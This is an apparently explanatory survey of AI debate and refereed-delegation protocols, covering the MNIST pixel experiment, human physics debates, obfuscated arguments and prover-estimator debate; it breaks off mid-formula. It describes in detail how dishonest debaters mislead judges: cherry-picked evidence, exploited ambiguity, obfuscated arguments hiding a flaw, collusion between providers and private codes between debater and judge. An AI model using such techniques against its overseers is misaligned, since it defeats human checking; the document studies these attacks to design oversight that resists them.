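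Suppose the computation costs $10, the profit is $1 and the cost of the dispute itself is negligible. Each provider receives $11 if their reports match, and the winner of a dispute receives $22. If Alice and Bob agree to report the same made-up answer, each can collect $11 for no work, but Alice can make $12 after costs by running the program and exposing Bob. If Bob is honest, Alice makes $1 after costs by being honest too, and almost certainly nothing by making up an answer. Kong and colleagues prove that both providers run the program honestly in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither can gain by deviating alone. The client then only has to compare two short reports.

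However, honesty isn't always a provider's best response to the other's strategy. If Alice knows that Bob will stop halfway through the program, she can run one step more than he does, make up the rest and still win the dispute, because the referee looks only at the first difference, where Alice is right. The referee may therefore accept a false result when both providers are dishonest.

The proof also has a more serious weakness: it assumes Alice and Bob can't make binding side deals. If Alice wants a false answer accepted, Bob can earn $12 by exposing her or $11 by submitting the same answer without doing any work, so an enforceable promise of more than $1 is enough to buy his cooperation. A company that secretly owns both providers doesn't need the promise. The mechanism is good at stopping two independent companies from being lazy, but a determined cheat can defeat it cheaply at these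 payments.

### Disputes in deployed systems

According to Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, one refereed-delegation protocol is used commercially to keep competing providers honest. Arun and colleagues trace Arbitrum and another rollup, Optimism, to the same idea. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* put the two rollups' combined market share at about 84% in 2023. None of these papers reports how many disputes occurred or how often a challenger exposed a false result, so they offer no real-world estimate of the location probability q.

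A low number of disputes would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that provers are honest or that nobody is checking. Planting deliberate errors could distinguish the two. At Truebit's planned rate, 100,000 tasks would include about 100 planted errors. If independent challengers reported all 100, the operator could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 3% of such errors.

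## The six-pixel debate experiment

A dispute over a computation ends at a step the judge can carry out, but many questions people want AI to answer have no such step. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed using an opponent for these questions too, with a person as the judge, which introduced the idea to AI safety. They intended debate mainly as a training method. The judge rewards the winning model, and over many debates both models should learn that honest answers win. After training, a model could answer questions without a debate.

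Language models were still too weak to argue in words, so Irving and colleagues tried the idea on pictures.

### The game

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits in white on black. Two debaters see the whole image and take turns showing the judge one pixel at a time, for a total of six pixels, or four in a harder version. They may reveal any pixel that isn't black, but they cannot change it. The judge sees only the revealed pixels and then decides which digit they fit best.

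The judge is a small neural network. Irving and colleagues trained it beforehand to recognize digits from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, and trained a second judge to do the same from four. On new images, again with random pixels, the six-pixel judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%. A blind guess among the ten digits is right about 10% of the time.

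The judge stopped learning once the debates began. Training it alongside the debaters would have required knowing the right answer to each debate, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Joint training can also let a debater and judge develop a private code, such as using a pixel near the left edge to signal "7". In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, a 2022 paper, a network that chose parts of MNIST images learned to cooperate with its judge in this way. The judge made few errors even though the parts it saw were uninformative. Adding an adversary stopped this cooperation.

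Both debaters were search programs, not trained models. Before every move, each program tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate how they would end. Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to argue for the true digit and the other to lie. If the honest debater usually wins against the best available lie, a model trained on this game should learn to be honest.

In the main version, the liar has to commit to a wrong digit before the debaters reveal any pixels and wins only if the judge prefers that digit to the true one. The debaters play nine games for each image, one for each wrong digit, and the liar wins the image if any of the nine lies succeeds. In the other version, the liar does not commit to a digit and wins if the judge chooses any wrong one.

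| How the pixels are chosen | Judge is right with 4 pixels | Judge is right with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| By two debaters, liar not committed | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| By two debaters, liar committed | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The 88.9% is the average of the honest debater's win rates when it moves first (87.4%) and when the liar does (90.4%). The liar needs only one lucky game in nine, so Irving and colleagues corrected for luck by averaging three runs of every game. Without this correction, the honest debater won 87.7% of the time with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

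Commitment matters a lot, especially with four pixels, where it accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement over random pixels. It helps because the honest debater can choose different pixels to answer each lie. Without commitment, the same two or three pixels have to help rule out all nine wrong digits, and the liar can switch to whichever wrong digit they fail to rule out. If the pixels were fixed, commitment would make no difference, because a judge that prefers the true digit to each of the nine wrong ones also ranks it first among all ten.

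### Why chosen pixels help

In one of OpenAI's examples, the digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest debater reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank. Six random pixels might include none from that corner, but a debater who sees the whole image can choose pixels there. The liar can search just as well but can only reveal pixels as they actually are. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is more likely to contain convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie.

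A model by Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, makes it possible to say when this is enough. Suppose that each pixel is independent evidence, so that it multiplies the judge's odds by some factor, and that each debater reveals three. Both will reveal their strongest evidence, and the judge's final odds are

starting odds × (three strongest factors for the truth) / (three strongest factors for the lie).

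In a hypothetical debate, the judge starts undecided between 5 and 6. Each of the best three pixels for 5 multiplies the odds of 5 by 10, and each of the best three for 6 multiplies the odds of 6 by 4. The judge ends at 1,000 to 64 in favor of 5, a probability of 94%.

The same formula shows that letting debaters choose the pixels can mislead the judge. Suppose 100 weak pixels each favor the truth by a factor of 1.1, and three misleading pixels each favor the lie by a factor of 4. Together, all the pixels favor the truth by more than 200 to 1. In a debate, however, the liar shows the three misleading pixels, the honest debater can only show three weak ones, and the judge favors the lie by 48 to 1. Six random pixels would include none of the misleading ones 83% of the time, and the judge would then reach the right answer. Random checks do better here because they sample from all the pixels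 evenly, while debaters pick the most extreme ones.

Real pixels aren't independent, and MNIST evidently resembles the first example more than the second. Still, a lying debater could persuade the judge particularly easily that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule against pointing to black pixels. Without that rule, an honest debater could easily disprove an 8 by pointing to a black spot where an 8 would be white.

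### Choosing without an opponent

Comparing debate with random pixels doesn't show whether the improvement comes from having an opponent or just from having somebody who can see the whole image. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* repeats the experiment and adds a condition with a lone persuader. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four. As in 2018, the judge is trained only on random selections. The persuader picks all four cells and names whichever digit it can make the judge believe most strongly, whether or not that digit is correct.

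The second column of figures below is for digits processed so that all ten have the same average image, which makes the judge easier to fool.

| Who chooses the four cells | Judge is right, ordinary digits | Judge is right, processed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random cells) | 60.6% | 58.0% |
| A lone persuader | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Two debaters | 88.8–89.9% | 72.8–75.8% |
| A helper backing the answer of a strong classifier | 99.2% | 99.7% |

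On ordinary digits, a lone persuader does as well as two debaters, so nearly all the improvement over random pixels comes from informed choice. In a debate, a debater trying to mislead the judge also chooses half the pixels, so the judge has less useful evidence.

Facing an opponent changes which answer the first debater chooses to defend. On the processed digits, this answer is right about 93% of the time, compared with 72% for the lone persuader's. The persuader can successfully defend any lie that four well-chosen cells will support, while a debater has to expect a reply and usually finds the truth easier to defend. The accuracy of the chosen answer matters more than whether the judge could have named the digit unaided, because the method is meant to train models to give honest answers. However, the advantage depends on a naive judge. With judges trained on evidence that the players had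 chosen, no form of debate clearly beat the lone persuader.

### One flaw is enough

In a verbal argument, unlike in a set of pixels, the conclusion rests on claims that rest on further claims. Under the 2018 proposal's special rule for such arguments, a debater defeats an argument by exposing a flaw in any one part and can leave the rest unanswered. In competitive debating, by contrast, judges penalize a team that fails to answer all of its opponents' arguments.

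Suppose a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for four levels. The tree contains 11,110 claims, 10,000 of them at the bottom. The opponent disputes one of the first ten, and the defender supports it with the ten claims beneath it. The opponent then disputes one of those, and they continue down the tree. After the opponent's fourth choice, the judge has seen 40 claims and checks only the last one chosen, which is at the bottom.

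This one line of argument can stand in for the whole tree for the same reason that bisection works. If a claim is false, either at least one of the ten claims beneath it is false or the claim doesn't follow from them. An opponent who recognizes the false claim at each level can therefore reach an error that the judge can see, or dispute a step that doesn't follow. If only one claim at the bottom is false, a line chosen at random would reach it once in 10,000 tries.

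Because the debate follows only one line, debaters may not change the subject. In an example from the proposal, Alice and Bob debate the best place for a vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob replies that Bali is better. Alice can object that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can answer that an expedited one takes only two weeks. But if Alice responds by suggesting Hawaii, she loses, because she has abandoned Alaska without answering Bob's objection to it.

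The rule suits proofs and programs much better than a case built from many weak clues. A historian with eight independent reasons for dating a letter to 1640 can be wrong about one and still have the right date. For such arguments, Irving and colleagues would have debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They thought this needed testing, since people often judge probabilistic arguments badly. They also expected some judges to find the rule unnatural. A judge who hears one moving argument and one misleading one from the same debater may still believe the moving one.

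Kovařík and Carey's model shows why some such rule is needed. Suppose the claim is that all ten steps of a proof are valid, and the judge initially gives each step a 50% chance. If the claim is true, an honest debater with three turns can show that three steps are valid, while the liar uses their turns on irrelevant facts. The judge hasn't seen the other seven steps, so puts the chance that all ten are valid at (1/2)^7, or 0.8%, and rejects a sound proof. If one step were invalid, the honest debater could show it in a single turn.

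The judge in this model treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it. Under the one-flaw rule, the judge instead considers that an opponent looked for an invalid step and produced none. How strongly this supports the answer depends on the opponent's ability to find flaws, which was inadequate when people later debated physics questions.

### What the pixels leave out

The pixel game doesn't test the one-flaw rule, because its judge adds up the evidence from all six pixels and no single pixel decides the result. Irving and colleagues designed a second game that comes closer to testing the rule. In it, two people argue in words over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel during the whole debate.

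Suppose the honest player says that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar might reply that it's a blade of grass next to a dog. The honest player points out that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, where there is no green. They go on until they disagree about the color of a particular pixel, and the honest player reveals it. Often nobody has to reveal a pixel, because a player who could reveal one but lets a claim about its color stand in effect admits that the claim is true. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and report that the honest player usually won, but they published no numbers.

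The evidence in an MNIST image is also spread over many pixels, unlike a planted flaw, so a judge who sees six random pixels is right 59.4% of the time. If everything depended on one of the image's 784 pixels, six random draws would find it 0.8% of the time, while a debater who knew where it was would find it every time. A chosen challenge could therefore beat random checks by far more than it did in this experiment. But the debaters could search using the judge's own verdicts, and they could see everything relevant at once. A challenger facing a long proof has neither advantage, so the 88.9% is not an estimate of the location probability q for any real text.

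The recognition probability r for a small 2018 image classifier is equally hard to apply to a person or language model reading an argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarizes later tests with arguments in words as showing that debate helped more consistently when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge.

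## Human debates on physics questions

The pixel game tested debate without words, but a liar has far more ways to mislead a judge when words are allowed. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than the person checking them. If a layperson pays a physicist for answers that look good, the physicist has no reason to make them right. The team wanted to know whether having a second physicist argue the other side would fix that.

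### Questions and judges

Most of the problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because the floating ice displaces its own weight of water. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

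The team looked for problems that the debaters understood well but smart, attentive judges often got wrong. A question about Slinky springs was unsuitable because, although videos show what the spring does, nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation for it, so the debaters had no reasoning to argue over.

Good judges were hard to find. Workers hired on Mechanical Turk rushed through the task. The team then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) reports that the team later returned to online workers, accepting only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition kept out people who might have answered the debate question without the debate.

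In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters and invited others who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to try to beat them. Judges now had five minutes for the final round. Neither write-up gives a win rate, so the experiments show ways debate can fail but provide no estimate of q or r.

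### Narrowing to one claim and one objection

In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, which made it easy to dodge questions. When an honest debater asked whether the answer would change if an iceberg's density varied, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections the other side had answered.

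Barnes later told Filan (2021) that a more careful reader would have the same trouble, because each physicist says the other has made a mistake, and somebody who doesn't understand the problem can only guess which accusation to pursue. The debaters know which mistake is real, so they should choose.

The team therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then raise objections to the other's argument. An objection can target one of the claims or the step from the claims to the conclusion. Each debater either concedes or challenges an objection to their own argument. The next round is only about one challenged objection and the claim it disputes. The judge decides who wins the last round, and that debater wins the debate.

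Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Part of the argument is that there are five primes up to 10, and the honest debater objects that there are four. In the next round, the dishonest debater claims that there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the honest debater objects that there is only one, 7. The judge can check this last claim by hand.

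The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so anything both sides accept counts as true, and a debater caught in a clear lie loses. Judging this way is much easier than weighing two whole arguments against each other.

### Who picks the next claim

When several objections are in dispute, someone has to pick one for the next round. In 2019, the team let the dishonest debater pick, as a worst case, so the honest debater had to be able to win every open dispute.

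Another option is to let chance decide which debater picks the next question. But a dishonest debater can return to the same pointless question whenever they are chosen, so that the debate never reaches a step the judge can understand. Barnes told Filan that she worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

Under the 2020 rules, a debater gave up a small part of their score to pick the next dispute. After each round, both debaters said whether they would do so.

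- If neither will pay, the debate ends.
- If one will pay, that debater picks.
- If both will pay, a random choice between them decides who picks.

Suppose a debater earns 100 points for winning and loses 2 for each pick. An honest debater who needs ten picks to reach a flaw nets 80 points, while a dishonest debater who makes ten picks against a sound argument finds nothing and loses 20. The rule only helps honest debaters who know where the flaw is.

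### Questioning an earlier copy

Short statements are often ambiguous, and dishonest debaters exploited this. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement of the ice and air may not, so the water need not spill. If it means the ice and air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning supported the claim under attack.

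The team's remedy was cross-examination, which requires saving a copy of each debater right after each statement. This is easy with an AI model. Later in the debate, the opponent can ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. If it always gives the same meaning, the opponent attacks the claim that is false under that meaning. If it picks between two meanings at random, ten questions will get both 99.8% of the time, and the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

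Since people can't be copied, the team devised two substitutes. If an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters can return to the original statement, settle its meaning and replay the debate from there. Or a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement can answer the question. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

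All of these rules assume that the honest debater can find the flaw. Barnes discovered that this assumption could fail when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction it would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual-motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which also ignores friction, implies that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and this seemed to mean that water would squirt farther from one pipe. She was fairly sure that the second argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

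Under the 2019 rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw. A dishonest debater could therefore build an obfuscated argument, whose flaw even they couldn't locate, instead of hiding a flaw they knew about.

Barnes and Christiano describe a method for defending an answer in a debate whether or not it is right. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help defend the answer if someone wrongly accepts it. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. If the opponent disputes either part, the debater supports that part in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to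 defend almost anything.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, the recipe worked for every physics question they studied. In their sample arguments, they saw no easy way to find the mistake without going through every statement.

### One false statement in 1,024

The same construction works in formal logic, where it is possible to calculate exactly how well the flaw is hidden. Let F be a false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. The debater chooses a statement A that, as far as either side can tell, is true with probability 1/2, and claims

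1. A
2. A ⇒ F.

The second claim means "if A, then F", which in logic is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the second claim is false if A is true. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The honest debater knows that F is false but doesn't know which claim to attack.

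To defend A, the debater chooses another statement, B, and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, the debater chooses a statement C and claims C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). If B and C are also true with probability 1/2, independently of A, there are four equally likely cases.

| Case | The one false statement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A | 1/4 |
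| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | 1/4 |
| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | 1/4 |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | 1/4 |

These clumsy formulas prevent extra errors. If the debater supported a true claim A with the simpler claims B and B ⇒ A, then B ⇒ A would also be true, but B might be false, and the argument would contain a second false statement.

Splitting a true statement in this way gives two true statements, and splitting a false one gives one true and one false. Exactly one statement at the bottom is false, however many levels the argument has. Ten levels give 2^10 = 1,024 statements, each equally likely to be the false one. Because the debate follows a single path down, the dishonest debater has to invent only ten statements like A and B, one per level.

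An honest debater with no idea which half is false has to guess right ten times in a row, so

q = (1/2)^10 = 1/1024.

A judge who ignored the debaters and checked 20 of the 1,024 statements at random would find the flaw 2% of the time, twenty times as often as an honest debater who guessed at each level. To match that rate, the honest debater would have to pick the half containing the flaw about 67% of the time at each level. Finding the flaw 95% of the time would require picking correctly 99.5% of the time at each level.

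The 2020 rules let debaters attach probabilities to claims, each conditional on the opponent's earlier claims being true. An honest debater can therefore say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that, if A is true, A ⇒ F is certainly false. These probabilities are accurate, but they don't tell the judge which claim is false.

A dishonest debater can also spread an error across many parts of an argument. Suppose the question is how many numbers in a huge range have some property, and the debater's answer is eight too high. Both sides can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones. The dishonest debater divides the range in two and adds about four to the estimate for each half, which is too little for the honest side to notice. After ten rounds of division, about eight of the 1,024 small ranges have a wrong count, so a random line of argument reaches a wrong count about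 0.8% of the time.

### Knowing that a claim is false but not where it fails

The number RSA-2048 has 617 digits and is the product of two primes that are extremely hard to find. Fast tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors, so an honest debater can know that RSA-2048 isn't prime without knowing what its factors are.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The debater picks a number X below the square root and claims there is no prime factor up to X and none between X and the square root. (Barnes and Christiano's version has no upper limit, but stopping at the square root leaves exactly one factor to find.) The honest debater knows one of these claims is false. But anyone who could always tell which one could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range that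 contains it, in about a thousand rounds. So if the honest debater can't factor the number, they can't reliably pick the false claim.

The dishonest debater can respond the same way. The honest argument relies on a proof that the primality test works, which has two parts. The first is that a lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that one of these must be wrong, but that they can't tell which. The judge then has two long arguments to assess, each with an opponent who says it contains an error but can't point to it.

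Barnes and Christiano don't believe this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find a mistake is then good evidence for the proof, whereas a failure to find a factor means little. Barnes also told Filan that the proof would not be very long, which suggests the judge could have every step checked.

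Barnes and Christiano worry more about cases in which sound and unsound arguments look alike, and they point out that some incorrect proofs were accepted for years. Sound physics arguments were long too. One honest argument already had around 30 statements when they had expanded less than half of it. At the lowest level of the argument, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask. Small doubts also add up. If each of 30 steps independently has a 4% chance of being wrong, there is a 71% chance that at least one is.

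### When random search would find a flaw

Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust such arguments only when a random search would find a flaw if there were one. This holds if the argument is short enough to search, or if its conclusion stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

Twenty random checks of 1,024 statements usually miss a single false one. But if a false conclusion requires at least 100 false statements, the same number of checks finds one or more of them at least 87% of the time. A historian's argument from many independent clues is robust in this way, but a chain of deductions usually isn't. Probabilistically checkable proofs are constructed to be.

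An AI model in training takes part in many debates, so the search for flaws can continue from one debate to the next. If a model makes 1,024-statement arguments with one flaw each in 100,000 debates, random picks will hit a flaw about 98 times, and the model may learn that such arguments are risky. With thirty levels, each argument has more than a billion statements, and the chance of hitting a flaw even once in 100,000 debates is about 1 in 11,000. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions depend on arguments too long and too fragile for such a search.

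This problem weakens the theoretical case for debate. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes claims whose proofs are exponentially long. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano argue, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of claims with proofs short enough for a polynomial-time judge that can use randomness to check. Such a judge could check the proof without an opposing debater. The 2025 protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* avoids the problem under certain stability assumptions.

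### Three possible replies

One reader suggested that each debater write out a complete argument before the debate, in language the judge can follow, so that the opponent could quote any passage that was wrong or unsupported. The team agreed that this works, but only if the debaters can write down the whole argument, which nobody can do when it has a billion statements. If there is enough computing power to check everything, debate is unnecessary, because a model trained to imitate a human checker can go through every step.

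This reply largely works for a 400-segment program or proof, because the author has already written down every segment and a challenger can read them all. The difficulty returns when a segment depends on something the author hasn't written down, such as a lemma that the author calls well known but would need hundreds of further steps to defend. Barnes had considered a similar rule to resolve ambiguity, under which debaters would list every claim they might need and could use only those. She dropped it because a hostile opponent can always ask about something the list doesn't cover, and the team adopted cross-examination instead.

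Cross-examination doesn't help against obfuscated arguments. It catches debaters who change their meaning or avoid committing to a position, but A, B and C can all be clear statements. A copy of the dishonest debater can consistently answer every question about what those statements mean, but it can't reveal where the flaw is because it doesn't know.

The honest debater could instead call the whole argument suspicious and start a debate about that. Barnes and Christiano saw this as the obvious next step, but it requires a reason the judge can follow. Barnes told Filan that in a mechanics debate she might object that arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a normal argument looks like. Even an expert may have only a feeling, from having solved many problems, that the approach gets messy. Such experience is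 hard to break into steps a judge can check, and a dishonest debater can claim to have it too.

It is unclear how often such an argument would defeat an expert. Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other physicists could find the flaws in theirs. Barnes acknowledged to Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works, though she was pessimistic about it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites later experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), in which debate was effective with strong human debaters. But success with human debaters may be weak evidence about AI models, because building obfuscated arguments may be a skill that people lack and models could learn.

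## Debate protocols for flaws that are hard to find

Obfuscated arguments defeat ordinary debate because the honest side has to name the false step and can't find it. Two later protocols address this. In doubly-efficient debate (2023), the debaters must write out every step, so the honest side can find an error by checking them all. In prover-estimator debate (2025), the honest side estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, without having to name the false step.

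### Writing out every step

The original debate proposal assumes an honest debater that can run for an exponential number of steps, which no real model can do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore look for protocols in which the honest debater does only slightly more work than the computation being debated takes, and the judge does far less. The honest debater must still win against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

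One example is a long contract that a language model drafted. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and whether it is right depends on how people would read it. Checking the contract is then a computation of T steps, some of which are questions to a person. The simplest protocol has three stages.

1. Alice writes down the outcome of every step, predicting how people would answer the questions.
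2. Bob names a step that he believes is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if necessary.

The table gives the resource requirements that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove for this protocol and two others, up to constant factors. S is the memory the computation uses, L is the length of a question put to a person, and K measures how sensitive the verdict is to small changes in people's answers.

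| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the computation | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Writing out the whole record | T log T | L log T | constant |
| Whole record, uncertain human answers | K²T log T | K² + L log T | K² |

The honest debater always wins when the answers are certain. If they are uncertain, the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate about 65 times and taking a majority vote would bring both error rates down to 5%. The same protocols work when Alice has to find the solution herself, such as a research plan, as long as she also writes an argument for it that people could check.

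During training, the debaters predict human answers, so developers need real people only for the step the judge checks. After training, developers trust Alice's answer unless Bob reports an error.

### When people would disagree

People disagree about the answers to many questions. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and she must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. For a doubtful study, she states the share of people who would call it clearly flawed, say 75%.

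Alice and Bob then make a random draw that comes out "flawed" 75% of the time. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. If they pick 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the review treats the study as flawed and continues. Neither can steer the draw, because the result is random as long as one of them picks a number at random.

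If Bob thinks the 75% is wrong, he can stop the debate there. The judge then polls people about that study, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

How close it must be depends on K. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of its final verdict by less than K × δ. Suppose a procedure asks 400 questions, and people answer "yes" to each 90% of the time. If the procedure needs only a majority of yeses, K is below 3. But if it needs all 400 answers to be "yes", and people are certain to give them, a 0.1% chance of "no" on each question lowers the probability of success from 100% to 67%. K is then above 300 and K² above 90,000, so asking people all 400 questions would take less human effort than the protocol. The protocol saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T, which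 is 20 here.

The constants are also large. Even for K = 1, the published version has the judge collect about 20 million answers to estimate one probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified a slightly different version in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, and advise readers to trust that version's constants instead.

### What Bob has to know

In all of these protocols, an honest Bob finds the error because he can go through the whole record and predict people's judgments very accurately. This assumption amounts to setting the location probability q to 1, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may attribute too much power to the models.

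Even a low error rate matters when the record is long. If Bob judges each of 400 steps correctly 99% of the time, he will probably notice a single flaw, but he will also suspect about four sound steps. If he picks one of the suspected steps at random, q is about 24%, still far better than the 5% chance from 20 random checks. People's errors are a separate problem, since the protocol will accept a false step that people consistently find convincing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some questions.

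The full record also takes a lot of work to produce. A model that submits code would have to document why every part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. Ordinary debate avoids this work by expanding only the disputed part of an argument. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover and no opponent.

### Probabilities instead of accusations

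Prover-estimator debate again expands only part of the argument. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the rules, and *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains them more informally.

1. Bob states the probability that the main claim is true. Alice's chance of a small opening bonus is the probability that Bob gives to her answer.
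2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. A random draw based on these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, which settles whether the main claim would hold. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
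5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process on it for higher stakes.
6. At the bottom, a person judges the last subclaim, and the same scoring rule compares Bob's probability with the verdict.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. Alice chooses which subclaim they pursue, whereas in an opponent-chosen challenge the opponent does. Chance decides only the imaginary outcomes in the consistency check.

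Suppose Alice correctly claims that a letter dates from 1640. She offers five independent clues, all sound, and the claim holds if at least three are. The opening bonus is $1, the stake on the consistency check is $80, and the stake on the human judgment is $6,400. (Each amount is 80 times the one before. The rules give this ratio if ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, two settings that the stability assumption defines.) Bob dishonestly gives the date a probability of 20%, which costs Alice 80 cents of her bonus on average. She says that 20% is too low.

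| Bob's probability for each clue | Implied probability of the date | Alice's average gain in the check | Alice's gain when a person judges one clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 20% | $0 | about $4,300 |
| 90% | 99% | $63 | $640 |
| 100% | 100% | $64 | $0 |

If Bob keeps his probabilities consistent with the lie, he loses heavily when a person confirms a clue. He loses least by telling the truth about the clues immediately, but he still loses $64 in the check. Lying gained him only 80 cents, so he would have done better to be honest from the start.

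### How an obfuscated argument loses

Now suppose Alice submits a program with 32 functions and claims that it works. Both debaters know that exactly one function is broken, but neither can tell which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to name the broken function, and he would have a 1 in 32 chance of guessing correctly.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives the whole program a 0% chance of being correct and says that exactly one function is broken, with each function equally likely to be the broken one. Alice therefore gets no opening bonus. She also earns nothing from the consistency check, because every random draw contains one broken function, which matches Bob's 0%.

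Alice then picks a function, and Bob estimates the probability that it is sound at 31/32. The completeness proof in the appendix uses this overall probability. If Alice says the estimate is too low, she wins $200 when the function is sound and loses $6,200 when it isn't. Winning is 31 times as likely as losing, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain from saying "too high" is also zero.

The judge probably never sees the broken function. The argument is still a bad choice for Alice because she earns nothing with it, while an honest answer with a suitable argument would have earned her the $1 bonus.

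But if Alice planted the flaw herself, the scoring rewards her for it. If she knows that function 7 is broken and Bob still gives it a probability of 31/32, she can pick it, say that his probability is too high and win $6,200, even though the judge sees the flaw. The theorem rules this out by letting Bob consult Alice's own strategy when he forms his probabilities. Irving, answering a reader of the forum post, said that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

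### What the theorems promise

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves one result for an honest Alice and another for a dishonest one. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, her average payoff is at least

(1 − ε)/n,

where n is the length of the question in bits and the largest stake is 1. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average payoff to at most

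P(Alice's answer is correct)/n + η,

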